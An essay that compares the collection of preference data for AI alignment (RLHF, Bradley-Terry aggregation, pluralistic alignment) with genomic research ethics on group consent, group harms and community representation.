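# Collecting the collective preferences of communities for AI alignment: what genomic research ethics offers

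## Preference data, group consent and why genomics is the comparison

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and value. Much of it relies on preference data, or records of which of several model responses people judge better. Developers almost always collect these judgements from individuals and then pool them. The pooled data affect how a model treats whole groups, such as speakers of a dialect, members of a church or an Indigenous nation. Most members of these groups never judged any responses, and nobody consulted the groups collectively.

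Genomics, the study of whole sets of genes, ran into a similar problem in the early 1990s. A blood sample from one person carries information about that person's relatives, and researchers also read it as information about everyone who shares the person's ancestry. The donor's consent may therefore not be enough to make the research acceptable. Genomic researchers have since tried several ways of involving groups. Whether these methods would help with preference data depends first on what those data are and how developers use them.

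### How preference data trains a model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's requests.
2. They show people, called raters or annotators, a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. With these choices they train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
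3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

No rater takes part in the last step. The scores stand in for the raters, including on prompts that no rater ever saw.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, then

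P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what the formula assumes about raters. It assumes that each response to a prompt has one true value, the same for everybody, and that each rater sees this value through a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. The difference between a rater's biases towards the two responses is assumed to be a random draw from a single bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, so the formula treats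 a rater's dissent as the result of a large random error.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. The formula fits this with a gap of about 0.85 points between their scores. The gap would be the same whether all 100 raters were wavering and leaned 70-30 towards A, or the 30 who preferred B all belonged to one religious community whose members would choose B every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such hidden types of rater, and that finding them requires rankings of three or more responses. A developer who had recorded each rater's community could check for such a split, but the standard training objective does not use that information.

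Pooling also means choosing a voting rule, whether or not anyone notices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would, by each response's chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%. B therefore gets the top score, although a majority prefers A. Many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's verdict. This can look like data cleaning, but here it makes A the winner without any rater changing their ranking.

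Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that Peking University hired 28 annotators for one well-known safety dataset. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to another dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations; 89.1% of its annotators identified as male, and the median age was 26. Some newer projects recruit much more widely, including one from Meta with 15,000 participants in five countries. Wider recruitment changes whose preferences are averaged, but each participant still answers alone. Outsiders mostly cannot check who the raters are for commercial models, since companies rarely publish their human preference data.

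AI models now also supply many of the judgements. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent, and says the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown. Machine labelling gives whoever writes the labelling model's instructions or principles more say over whose preferences count.

### Three things people call a "collective preference"

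Halpern and colleagues describe reward modelling as collapsing conflicting judgements "into a single collective preference". Other people would use "collective preference" to mean something quite different, and an invented case helps to distinguish the meanings.

An AI developer might want to know whether its assistant should retell a community's sacred stories to any user who asks. It could show 1,000 members of the community two responses, one that retells a story and one that declines. If 60% prefer the retelling, that figure is an *aggregate preference*, a statistical summary of individual answers.

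The developer could instead ask the same 1,000 people what their community ought to want, and 70% might answer that assistants should decline unless the elders agree. The two results are consistent, because a person can enjoy a story and still think it isn't theirs to give away. But the second result is still a count of individual answers.

Or the community could hold its own meeting, hear the elders and the people who disagree with them, and settle on a rule by a procedure its members accept as their own. Only a rule reached this way is a *collective preference* in the strict sense. Few members may have picked it in a private survey, and a dominant faction may have pushed it through, which such a survey would have exposed. So neither the survey nor the meeting can simply replace the other.

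The anthropologist Morris Foster, who wrote background papers for the planners of a map of human genetic variation, distinguishes populations from communities in *Ethical Issues in Developing a Haplotype Map with Socially Defined Populations*. A *population* is a set of people whom someone groups by ancestry or another trait, whether or not they ever act together. A *community* has shared interests and regular dealings that allow it to make decisions. Some communities, such as Native American tribes, have formal authorities that can give or refuse consent to research, but others do not. A developer can calculate an aggregate preference for either kind of group, but only a community can reach a collective one.

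### Pluralistic alignment

Some alignment researchers have tried to get away from the single average. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train models to serve people whose values differ, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gave its three usual forms their names:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that count as acceptable in public debate.
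- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully follows one specified perspective.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives different answers in the same proportions as some target population.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates three kinds of pluralistic alignment with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton reply covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A steered reply reasons from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model gives the three answers in the same proportions.

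A model can match the overall distribution of answers and still be wrong about every group. In another hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. One group says yes 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still exactly matches the overall figure of 50% yes, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Their survey sorts the people whose preferences define success into whole populations, countries or regions, and demographic subgroups. Researchers can measure each group's preferences with a questionnaire, so a developer could succeed at all three forms of pluralism without any community having taken a position or agreed that a model should represent it.

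### Individual consent and the Human Genome Diversity Project

Research on people has long relied on *informed consent*, in which researchers explain a study's procedures, purpose and risks, and the person freely agrees or refuses to take part. An ethics review board (in the United States, an institutional review board) examines the plan beforehand and can require changes or reject it. Both safeguards centre on the individual participant.

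Biobanks, which store samples and health data for many studies, already stretch this arrangement. A donor often signs years before anyone has thought of a particular study, so many biobanks ask for *broad consent* to unspecified future uses. AI training stretches the arrangement further. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes models trained on decades of public brain datasets, which different teams gathered for different purposes and under different protocols.

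According to Foster, genetic research on named populations also creates collective risks that individual consent and review boards cannot fully address. Geneticists learned this publicly through the Human Genome Diversity Project.

Scientists proposed the project in 1991, soon after work began on sequencing the human genome. They planned to collect blood samples from around 500 populations across all inhabited continents and grow lasting cell lines from them to study human migration and evolution. In *Shaping the Future of Genetic Diversity in Humans*, Balaji and Cook-Deegan describe the opposition that followed. Indigenous organisations feared that outsiders would exploit the samples and patent what they found in them. Some Indigenous people felt that the scientists saw them as human fossils, to be sampled before they died out. In 1993 the World Congress of Indigenous Peoples named the project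 the "Vampire Project", and opponents called for a halt.

The organisers responded with a Model Ethical Protocol that called for sharing benefits with donors and their communities. They intended to get approval from local review boards and from national or regional authorities before any new sampling. Critics found this insufficient and wanted the community itself to consent before sampling began, along with clear rules on ownership and protection against patents. In today's terms, they were asking for *community consent*, which lets a community stop the research, rather than *community engagement*, in which researchers ask for its views but keep the final say. The organisers' answers raised more questions about group consent, and the project never completed its planned survey. Scientists still use a collection of about 1,064 cell lines that bears the project's name.

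Balaji and Cook-Deegan think the episode changed the field, and they point to the International HapMap Project, which took up ethical questions at its first meetings in 2002. Their account draws on documents and only six interviews, which is thin evidence for a causal claim. Foster gives it some support, though. In his papers, he told the HapMap's planners that they could not consider the project apart from the earlier controversies. Later conflicts kept attention on the issue, including the Havasupai Tribe's dispute with Arizona State University over the reuse of its members' blood samples.

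### The analogy and its first weakness

The argument for comparing the two fields is that data from one member of a group also gives information about other members. Foster points out that when a study links a named population to a disease, the finding can affect every member, including those who never took part. For example, people from groups reputed to be at high risk of sickle cell trait, an inherited blood condition, have been stigmatized even though they did not carry the gene themselves.

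Suppose a developer recruits 200 members of a small church as raters and trains a model to answer "as a member of this church would". Users will take its answers as the church's view and may treat all members accordingly, including those who weren't raters. This would be a *group harm*, which reaches people through their membership or damages the group itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the same concern about AI in research generally, that a system can harm a group without identifying anyone in it, so individual consent may not be enough.

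An obvious weakness of the analogy is that people inherit DNA but form their preferences and keep changing them. Full siblings share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so a laboratory can use one sibling's genome to calculate how likely the other is to carry a given variant. Researchers have no comparable rule for inferring the preferences of the rest of a congregation from those of 200 churchgoers. Lambert notes that preferences "constantly drift", that the visual layout of the choices affects them, and that rating many examples in a row may shift them.

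This weakens the developer's claim to know what the group wants, but it does much less to weaken the group's complaint, because an inaccurate description can hurt the church as badly as an accurate one. A more important difference is that preferences change, including through debate within the community. A blood sample from 1995 can still be used to read its donor's genome, but a set of preference judgements can go out of date, and permission to use it may then cover views the group has since dropped.

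Group labels fit badly in genomics as well. Foster stresses that most genetic variation lies within groups and that migration, intermarriage and adoption blur the lines between them. Much of the anger at the Human Genome Diversity Project concerned ownership, profit and control, none of which depends on heredity. Rules about who may attach findings to a group's name might well have a counterpart in preference data, though rules about kinship probably do not.

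### How far anyone has joined the two fields

Ziems and colleagues end their discussion of pluralism with a short warning that many communities, particularly Indigenous ones, do not want AI developers to collect their data and opinions. They urge respect for a group's right to opt out entirely, but the passage includes no procedure for doing so.

There is at least one working example of group consent to AI training. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes a dataset of singing that the Serpentine gallery in London built with 15 British choirs for an exhibition. The choirs consented to training, and the gallery appointed a steward for the data. The choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

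*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed proposal. It suggests "consent assemblies", panels of randomly selected people who hear from companies, regulators and independent groups, and then decide on behalf of a wider population whether some use of data may go ahead. A panel could refuse or set conditions. One of the paper's two scenarios is the training of generative AI. One outside expert reviewed the scenarios, but no assembly has met. The panels are modelled on citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to stand in for a population, unlike a tribal council that rules on a genetic study, which already holds authority in its community.

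As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of genomic-style community consent for a preference dataset, so direct evidence on how such consent works has to come from genomics. The case for applying it to preference data rests on argument.

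## Finding out how a group could be harmed

A developer has to know what could go wrong, and for whom, before it can usefully ask a community for permission. Genetics offers terms for describing such harms and several cases in which researchers considered them too late.

### Harm to members and harm to the group itself

*Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007), by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, distinguishes two meanings of "group harm". It can mean harm to individuals because they belong to a group, or harm to a "structured" group, which has a continuing existence, an organisation and interests of its own.

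If a study links a disease to an ethnic group and an insurer then refuses to cover one of its members, the insurer harms that person, but the ethnic group has no council or treasury that could lose anything. A tribe can be harmed as a body, even if nobody treats any single member worse. For example, a study might contradict the tribe's account of where it came from, and an opponent could use the finding to fight the tribe's land claim.

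In a second paper, *Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* (2008), Hausman also asks whether the harm comes from doing the research or from its results. Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of harm, which a blog review of the paper, *Genetic Research* (2008), lists with examples:

| | Harm to members | Harm to an organised group |
|---|---|---|
| From doing the research | The mere existence of a study stigmatizes members | Taking tissue has a ritual meaning and weakens the group's solidarity |
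| From the results | An insurer refuses a member over a susceptibility it believes the group shares | Findings refute the group's beliefs about its origins, or cost it commercial gains |

Researchers can consult an organised group. Hausman thinks consulting an unorganised one, such as African Americans, is often infeasible and may backfire, because it draws attention to a social category whose members may differ a great deal genetically. For these groups, Hausman hesitantly prefers regulation. For Indigenous groups, Hausman wants "whoever regulates research" to make researchers inform the people they study and let them raise concerns with the authorities. The reviewer finds this too vague, which is fair, since it doesn't say who that regulator is.

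Even an organised group can go unheard if researchers recruit its members one by one. *Overvaluing individual consent ignores risks to tribal participants* (Tsosie, Yracheta and Dickenson, 2019) points out that genomic studies often rely on individual consent for tribal members who live away from their communities, although the risks extend to the whole tribe. An earlier talk, *Harmonizing individual and community ethics to protect Tribal concerns in genomics research* (Tsosie, 2018), went further and called consent inadequate if it leaves out the risk to a small group. An adult tribal member living in a city may want to take part, which could be a reason not to give the tribe a veto, but it doesn't justify leaving the group risk out of the consent form. Preference data would make the problem worse, because an online platform can recruit 50 members of a tribe without the tribal council hearing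 of it.

### How harm arose in genetics

CHIRON's *Cases of Group Harm in Biorepository Research*, a discussion text for people who work with stored samples, traces harm to groups to many small choices made during a study. The first is what to study. In 2012 Kim and colleagues studied the "genetic origins" of Native Hawaiians. Some of the samples came from a cohort that other researchers had set up mainly to study cancer. Native Hawaiians have told researchers that they want their samples used for problems such as heart disease and diabetes. Donors to such collections often give broad consent, which makes it hard to say whether an origins study went beyond what they agreed to.

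Researchers later choose how to group people. In 2002 Rosenberg and colleagues analysed samples from the collection named after the Human Genome Diversity Project. Their software sorted people by genetic similarity into as many clusters as the analysts chose. With six clusters, the groups lined up with major world regions. The paper reported that 93 to 95% of genetic variation lay within the clusters, but many readers, including scientists, took the match with world regions as evidence for biological races.

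Both findings can be true. Any one genetic marker barely separates the clusters, but a computer can combine hundreds of small differences in frequency to guess where a person's ancestors lived. The guess can be accurate even though two people from the same cluster differ almost as much as two people from different ones. The scholar Dorothy Roberts objected that nothing in the findings made six clusters a better description than ten, fifteen or twenty. The researchers later said that they had not set out to find races, but by then the six-cluster picture had become famous.

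In the "warrior gene" case, researchers' remarks to reporters seem to have done more damage than the genetic finding itself. At a 2006 conference in Australia, a research team reported that the Māori people in its sample had higher rates of a gene variant connected to tobacco and alcohol use. The gene's nickname already tied it to aggression. The researchers told the press that "historically Māori were fearless warriors" and related this to supposed violence among Māori today. They later retreated from these statements, which no ethics board reviewing the blood sampling would have foreseen.

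CHIRON picked these cases because they are notorious. They show that harm can arise at any stage of a study, but not how often it does.

### Why removing the group's name gives false protection

To prevent such harms, the planners of the HapMap considered removing the population labels from its 270 samples, which came from four populations in Nigeria, Japan, China and the United States. They decided to keep the labels. Grants and publications named the researchers and their institutions, so anyone could guess where the donors lived, and a geneticist could identify the populations by comparing the samples with older datasets. Without labels, outsiders would have described the donors in their own way, perhaps inaccurately, while the donors believed they were protected. Naming the populations let donors weigh the consequences for their group and have some say in how the project described it.

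Naming groups also had a drawback. In 2003 the US genome institute met with leaders in American Indian health research, most of whom did not want tribes to take part at that time. They worried that the map would make it easier to study population history, which can conflict with a tribe's religious beliefs or legal claims. The planners left tribal samples out of the initial set. Once they had ruled out anonymity for groups, they had to decide whether to collect from some groups at all.

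Almost the same argument applies to preference data. If a developer deletes the column that records each rater's community, the language, place names and topics of the prompts will often still reveal it, as in a set of response comparisons written in Welsh about chapel life. The developer also can no longer check whether a 70-30 split among its raters follows community lines. Deleting raters' names is still worthwhile because it protects them as individuals.

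A narrow label for a sample does less damage than a broad one. The HapMap's planners insisted that donors from one residential community at Beijing Normal University did not represent all the people of China, which officially recognises 56 ethnicities. By the same reasoning, "60 adults from one congregation in Cardiff, 2026" is a better label than "Welsh Christians".

### The US rule on long-range effects

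Ethics boards in the United States may miss such problems. Under the Common Rule, the federal policy for research on people, they weigh the risks to participants against the benefits and the importance of the knowledge gained. But they must leave out of this assessment the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as a study's influence on public policy (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), eCFR).

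How much group harm this excludes depends on interpretation. A federal advisory committee, SACHRP, proposed a test of "causal proximity" in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. If the study stigmatizes the families of young offenders, the effect is direct and a board should consider it. If politicians later cite the study to justify putting such families under surveillance, the harm depends on a chain of other people's decisions and falls outside the board's remit.

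On this reading, many group harms count, but boards may be more cautious in practice. Seven months later, in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the same committee wrote that most boards would take the clause to rule out protection against group harms from profiling or from reinforcing existing bias. It also pointed out that the regulations let a board count benefits to society at large but not the corresponding harms. An earlier version of this advice, published by HHS, the US health department, notes that tribal sovereignty gives Native Americans some protection, which the Havasupai dispute showed they needed, but that many other groups with strong shared values have nothing comparable.

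Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025) argue in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* that boards should systematically consider how research could harm groups, and that researchers should tell participants about these risks. They also think regulators should reconsider when a board may waive consent.

In their reply, *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) share the worry but reject the remedy. They write that review boards are already overloaded and poorly equipped to anticipate downstream consequences. Telling participants about a group risk doesn't let them escape it either, because someone who declines is still exposed if other members agree. They prefer schemes like Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, in which faculty members help researchers think through possible harms before they receive grant money. They concede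 that such schemes are labour-intensive and could become a checklist.

Most preference data would not reach an American ethics board under either proposal. PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), by the head of an association for research ethics, explains why so much AI research escapes review. Companies hold much of the data, other data are public or stripped of names, and the most serious harms fall on the people on whom the finished tool is later used. The Common Rule therefore matters here mainly as a warning to anyone designing a review for preference data, because a review that copied the clause could exclude most of the harms it was meant to consider.

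### What 60 answers reveal about 650 people

The point about opting out is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a community has 650 adults, and a developer asks a random sample of 60 whether an AI assistant may describe the community's burial customs to outsiders. Fifty-four of them, or 90%, say no. The standard error, which measures how far such a figure typically strays by the luck of the draw, is

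√(0.9 × 0.1 / 60) × √((650 − 60) / (650 − 1)) ≈ 0.037

The second square root slightly reduces the error because the sample is a sizeable part of the community. Multiplying the error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 7 percentage points, so the developer can estimate that between 83% and 97% of all adults object.

The best estimate is that 585 people object. Only 54 of them answered the question, and the other 531 are among the 590 people who never took part. An outsider who assumes that a particular non-participant objects will be right about nine times in ten. If one of the 54 withdraws, the share of objectors among those who answered changes from 54 out of 60 to 53 out of 59, which still rounds to 90%.

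Sixty answers from a community of 650 would give nearly the same precision as 60 from a town of 65,000. But outsiders who know the smaller community can more easily recognize the people described.

These figures assume random sampling, meaning that every adult had the same chance of selection and the people selected did answer. Suppose instead that all 60 were volunteers from a traditional wing of 200 adults, 90% of whom object, while the other 450 adults are evenly split. The true number of objectors would be 180 + 225 = 405, or 62%. The formula would still give 90%, plus or minus 7 points, because it allows for chance variation in sampling but not for who volunteers. The community would then have to live with a description that overstates objection by 28 points.

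### How preference data could harm a group

Four harms seem most likely, and Hausman's distinction divides them evenly. Two fall mainly on members.

A model asked to answer as a member of some community may produce a *stereotyped imitation*, a caricature that users then apply to the members they meet. This is close to Hausman's stereotyping harm, and it can happen without malice.

*Profiling and targeted persuasion* require someone who wants to exploit the data. A reward model trained on one community's choices gives high scores to wording the community tends to prefer. The developer uses these scores to make answers acceptable to the community, but a campaigner or fraudster could use them to pick the message most likely to persuade members, including those who never rated anything.

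The other two harms fall on the community as a body, if it is organised enough to have interests of its own. One is the *exposure of sensitive norms*. To learn what a community allows to be said about sacred stories, a developer has to show raters responses that break its rules. A rater who rejects a response because it mentions a restricted part of a ceremony has confirmed to the developer that this part exists and is restricted. This harm happens while preferences are being collected, before any training, so improving the model later cannot undo it.

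The last harm is that *one faction's view becomes fixed as the group's*. For example, a church might be divided over whether women may preach. If a developer recruits raters through the pastor and most of them share the pastor's opinion, the model could then present that opinion to every user as the church's belief. Pooled training can let majorities outweigh minorities, which may hide the split further. Members who disagree would have to argue against their own church and also dispute the answers of a model that many outsiders consult first. Genetics has no close equivalent, because a poorly chosen set of blood samples can misdescribe a population but doesn't favor one side of a dispute within it.

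### How well models imitate groups

Stereotyped imitation is the best studied of the four, because researchers have been testing whether language models could replace people in surveys. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made the largest comparison with human participants described here. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities, and asked nine open-ended questions. For each identity, they collected answers from members and from outsiders who tried to answer as a member would, then checked which group's answers the models' answers resembled more.

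The models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what its members said. On questions about what it is like to have the identity, the researchers made 24 comparisons per identity (six measures of similarity on each of four models). The answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 when models spoke as a person with impaired vision, 16 when they spoke as a non-binary person, and 23 when they spoke as a White person. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Their explanation is that online text rarely shows who wrote it, and that text naming an identity is often written by someone who doesn't share it.

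The effect disappeared on annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic. Of the tasks tested, these are the closest to rating a model's responses, so a model filling in for a community's raters might distort their choices less than their voice. However, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which compares model judges with the full spread of a group's judgements, not just the average, warns that naming a group in the prompt can move a model's judgements away from the group's real ones as well as towards them.

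Wang and colleagues' study used models from 2023, but newer experiments have found related faults. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers on behalf of one group were more alike than those of its real members. *StereoTales* (2026) summarizes the wider literature as showing that models can match a group's average but still lose the variety within it.

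The evidence on differences *between* groups is harder to reconcile. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with two large surveys of people and found that the models exaggerated the influence of identity. In the American survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in a model's answers.

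Too little variety within groups could produce such figures by itself. Suppose two groups of equal size answer on a ten-point scale and average 4.5 and 5.5, with a variance of 2.25 inside each group. The gap between the averages adds 0.25 to the total variance, so group membership explains 0.25 / 2.5, or 10%, of it. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but its answers have a variance of only 0.125 inside each group, that share rises to 0.25 / 0.375, or 67%. A person's group then appears to predict their answer much better than it really does.

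Two other studies found the opposite problem, that models hardly distinguish between groups. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), the model often gave very similar answers for groups whose human members disagreed strongly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) used published results from Pew opinion surveys and swapped the entire demographic identity in the prompt. This changed the answers by less than 2% of the model's error. If a model is off by 20 points for some group, the swap shifts its answer by less than half a point, and not reliably in the right direction. Racial attributes had the weakest effect, and that effect depended most on the wording of the prompt.

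The subject matter may explain part of the disagreement, since the largest exaggerations concerned politics. Judging from these studies, a developer can't predict which way a model will misrepresent a given community. It would have to compare the model's answers with real members' answers, including how much each set varies.

All these experiments assign an identity through the prompt, and none trains a model on a community's own preferences. Wang and colleagues expressly make no claim about models trained on new data that link authors' identities to their text, and such data might well reduce the caricature. In genetics, a group that withholds its samples makes many findings about it impossible. Models, however, already imitate communities and will go on doing so whether or not the communities cooperate, so refusing to collect preferences is not automatically the safe choice.

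### Questions for a harm assessment

For preference data, a harm assessment should at least answer these questions:

1. Whom will the data describe? Is there an organised body with interests of its own, or only people who share a trait?
2. Could the prompts or the answers reveal something that members keep from outsiders?
3. Could someone identify the group without its label? If so, what wording would claim no more than the sample supports?
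4. How much do members disagree, and which of them are missing from the sample?
5. Will the model speak as the group, judge on its behalf, or only avoid offending it? Who could use it to target members?
6. How likely, how serious and how foreseeable is each harm, and how directly would it follow from something the collector does? (These are SACHRP's four criteria.)
7. What do models already do to this group without the data?

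Many of the answers will concern things the collector doesn't control. Watson, Cadigan and Ellis object that the harms Chapman and colleagues fear, such as discrimination, criminalization or eugenics, lie mostly outside and downstream of the research. CHIRON's cases partly support their objection. A Swedish researcher, Cecilia Dhejne, has spoken out against political misuse of her 2011 study of transgender people who had surgery, but the misuse has continued. A developer that publishes a preference dataset would be no more able to stop a campaigner from training on it.

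Still, the objection is narrower than it first seems. Rosenberg's team chose how to present the six clusters, and the "warrior gene" team chose what to tell reporters. A company that collects preference data and runs the model has considerably more control than a geneticist who publishes a paper, because it can stop the model from producing statements in a community's name and correct a bad imitation after release. It gives up most of that control once it publishes the data or the model's weights.

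## Deciding who the community is and who may speak for it

Once a developer knows which people a dataset could harm, it has to find someone who can speak for them. In genomics, the bioethicist Eric Juengst argued early on that this search was misguided.

### Juengst's argument against group permission

The subtitle of Juengst's *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998) calls the idea "conceptually confusing, morally hazardous, and practically useless". The argument has five steps:

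1. Population genomics studies *demes*, groups of people whose ancestors mostly had children with one another.
2. Nobody can tell where one deme ends and the next begins until researchers have analysed the samples, so there is nobody to ask beforehand.
3. A deme also has no moral standing. It is a pattern of ancestry, not a body that anyone could wrong.
4. Researchers could ask a social group, such as a tribe, to stand in for the deme. A tribe does have moral standing, but using it this way unfairly exposes it to the risks of the research.
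5. The tribe's approval cannot protect it from those risks.

Juengst concluded that geneticists should either avoid targeting social groups or find other ways to protect them. Otherwise, individual participants might have to protect the groups they care about, and scientists might have to warn them that they need to do so.

Step 2 mostly fails for preference data. A developer who wants to know how Welsh chapel-goers judge answers about funerals has picked a social group before recruiting anyone, and that group isn't a proxy for another population. A developer could instead use software to sort raters by their choices and train a separate reward model for each cluster. Such a cluster is much like a deme, because nobody could have identified it before collecting the data and its members don't know they belong to it. Asking the cluster for permission makes no sense, so the developer can do little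 more than follow Juengst's advice to warn individuals.

Step 3 applies to "raters under 30" but not to a chapel, which is an organised group in Hausman's sense.

Step 5 is harder to dismiss. Suppose two congregations belong to the same denomination, and one agrees to take part while the other refuses. When users ask the model what the denomination believes, the congregation that refused has to live with the other's answers. But its members did not have to reveal which subjects are off limits. A developer that runs the model can also promise that the model will not answer in that congregation's name. Asking a group's permission therefore protects it better here than Juengst thought it could in genetics, though not completely.

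Defenders of community review reply that it can be useful without being a veto. In *The role of community review in evaluating the risks* (1999), Foster, Sharp and colleagues draw on work with two Native American communities to argue that only members may be able to recognize some culturally specific risks, and that existing review boards can take these concerns into account without letting the community block a study. This is a good answer to the charge that community review is "practically useless", since a review is worthwhile if it prevents one avoidable harm, but it does not help a community that wants the power to refuse.

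Juengst also asked where group permission would stop. In the companion article *Group Identity and Human Diversity*, he points out that the same logic would give groups a say over epidemiological surveys and screening programmes. With preference data, the obvious next case is opinion polling. Pollsters publish what Catholics think about contraception without asking the bishops, and few people would want the bishops to have a veto. A dataset that only measures opinion seems no different. But a model trained to answer *as* a Catholic produces statements in Catholics' name, including on questions nobody asked the raters, which gives the church a stronger claim to be asked.

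### What each kind of body can decide

Natri (2024), in *Toward Justice and Community Empowerment in Genomics Studies on Sensitive Traits*, cites expert agreement that researchers should "engage the people with the most at stake in the study", at least when the line of research is new to them. That identifies the people but not their representatives. Five situations are common, and they support quite different decisions about preference data:

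| Who there is to ask | Where its authority comes from | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sovereign tribal government | Its own laws and citizens | Whether anyone may recruit on its land or put its name on a dataset | What other tribes accept, or that a citizen must take part |
| A mandated organisation, such as an inter-tribal health board | The governments or groups it serves | The positions they have authorised it to take | Consent for a tribe that has not delegated this |
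| A standing advisory group | Usually whoever appointed it | Advice on wording, recruitment and likely harms | Consent, unless the community has given it that power |
| A panel chosen by lot | Fair selection, plus any power the organisers promised it | What a cross-section of members accepts after hearing the evidence | Matters the community reserves for particular people, such as elders |
| No recognised body | None | Each person can decide about their own answers | Whether a dataset may speak for the group |

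Tribal governments have the clearest authority to speak for their communities. The United States recognises 574 tribes, and many have their own research codes or review boards. An expert told IRB Advisor in *NIH Reaches Out to Native Americans to Join All of Us Study* that the tribe and its board have jurisdiction when researchers recruit on tribal land.

A mandated organisation can press for rules on behalf of many governments. The National Indian Health Board's *Resolution 20-04* (2020) called on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set policies for tribal oversight of citizens' data. The board serves all federally recognised tribes, but it asked NIH to consult them and did not offer its own approval as a substitute for consultation.

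Advisory groups are easier to set up but also easier to get wrong. *Ethical and legal implications of whole genome and whole exome sequencing*, a review of genomics in Africa, recommends that their members reflect the community's social and economic make-up. It also notes a lack of guidelines for community engagement and warns that poor selection can produce "pseudo-community engagement". A developer that appoints its own advisers can easily choose people who already like the project.

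Choosing by lot removes that temptation but can miss small minorities. If women under 25 make up 5% of a large community, the chance that a random panel of 30 includes none of them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The organisers can reserve seats for small minorities, but then somebody has to decide which ones.

Many groups have no body that can speak for them. McNealy and Doerr (2024), in *Community Consent*, give as examples communities whose members live far apart, or belong through self-identification or a diagnosis. They want researchers to find out who can best represent such a community and to state as a limitation in the published study that full representation is impossible.

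Another option is to create a new body to speak for the community. *Genetic research and the collective good* (BMJ, 2023) proposes treating research participants and the people who may benefit as one collective, which defines its own good and helps govern the research. For preference data, this could mean raters plus the people likely to use the model. Such a collective could reasonably speak for itself, but it would leave out people the model describes who neither rate nor use it.

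### Tribal citizens who live off tribal lands

Even a sovereign government's authority becomes uncertain when its citizens move away. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two million people are enrolled in US tribes and about 71% of them live outside tribal lands. Researchers can therefore recruit roughly 1.4 million enrolled members without entering tribal lands.

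The workshop met online over three days in 2021, and 36 people attended at least one day. Its central idea was solidarity, which one attendee explained as "caring for members of the group". On this view, a tribe's duty to protect its citizens extends beyond the reservation. History supports this view, because federal policies deliberately moved Native people into cities to weaken their ties to land and family. If a tribe lost its say whenever a citizen moved to a city, those policies would still be weakening those ties.

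Attendees disagreed more about who should make the final decision than about this duty. One suggested that researchers ask the tribal council for its official position on a study and share it with urban citizens, who would then decide for themselves. Another compared collecting samples off the reservation to going to another country and taking its data, and wanted NIH to enforce tribal approval. Others recommended written agreements under which urban Indian organisations or community advisory boards would oversee research in cities. Another proposal was to include in university ethics forms a list of tribes that already have agreements with the university. Researchers working with a tribe not on the list would have to submit an engagement plan.

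The organisers had invited people for their expertise, so the attendees could not commit any tribe to these ideas. The notes also date from five years before publication.

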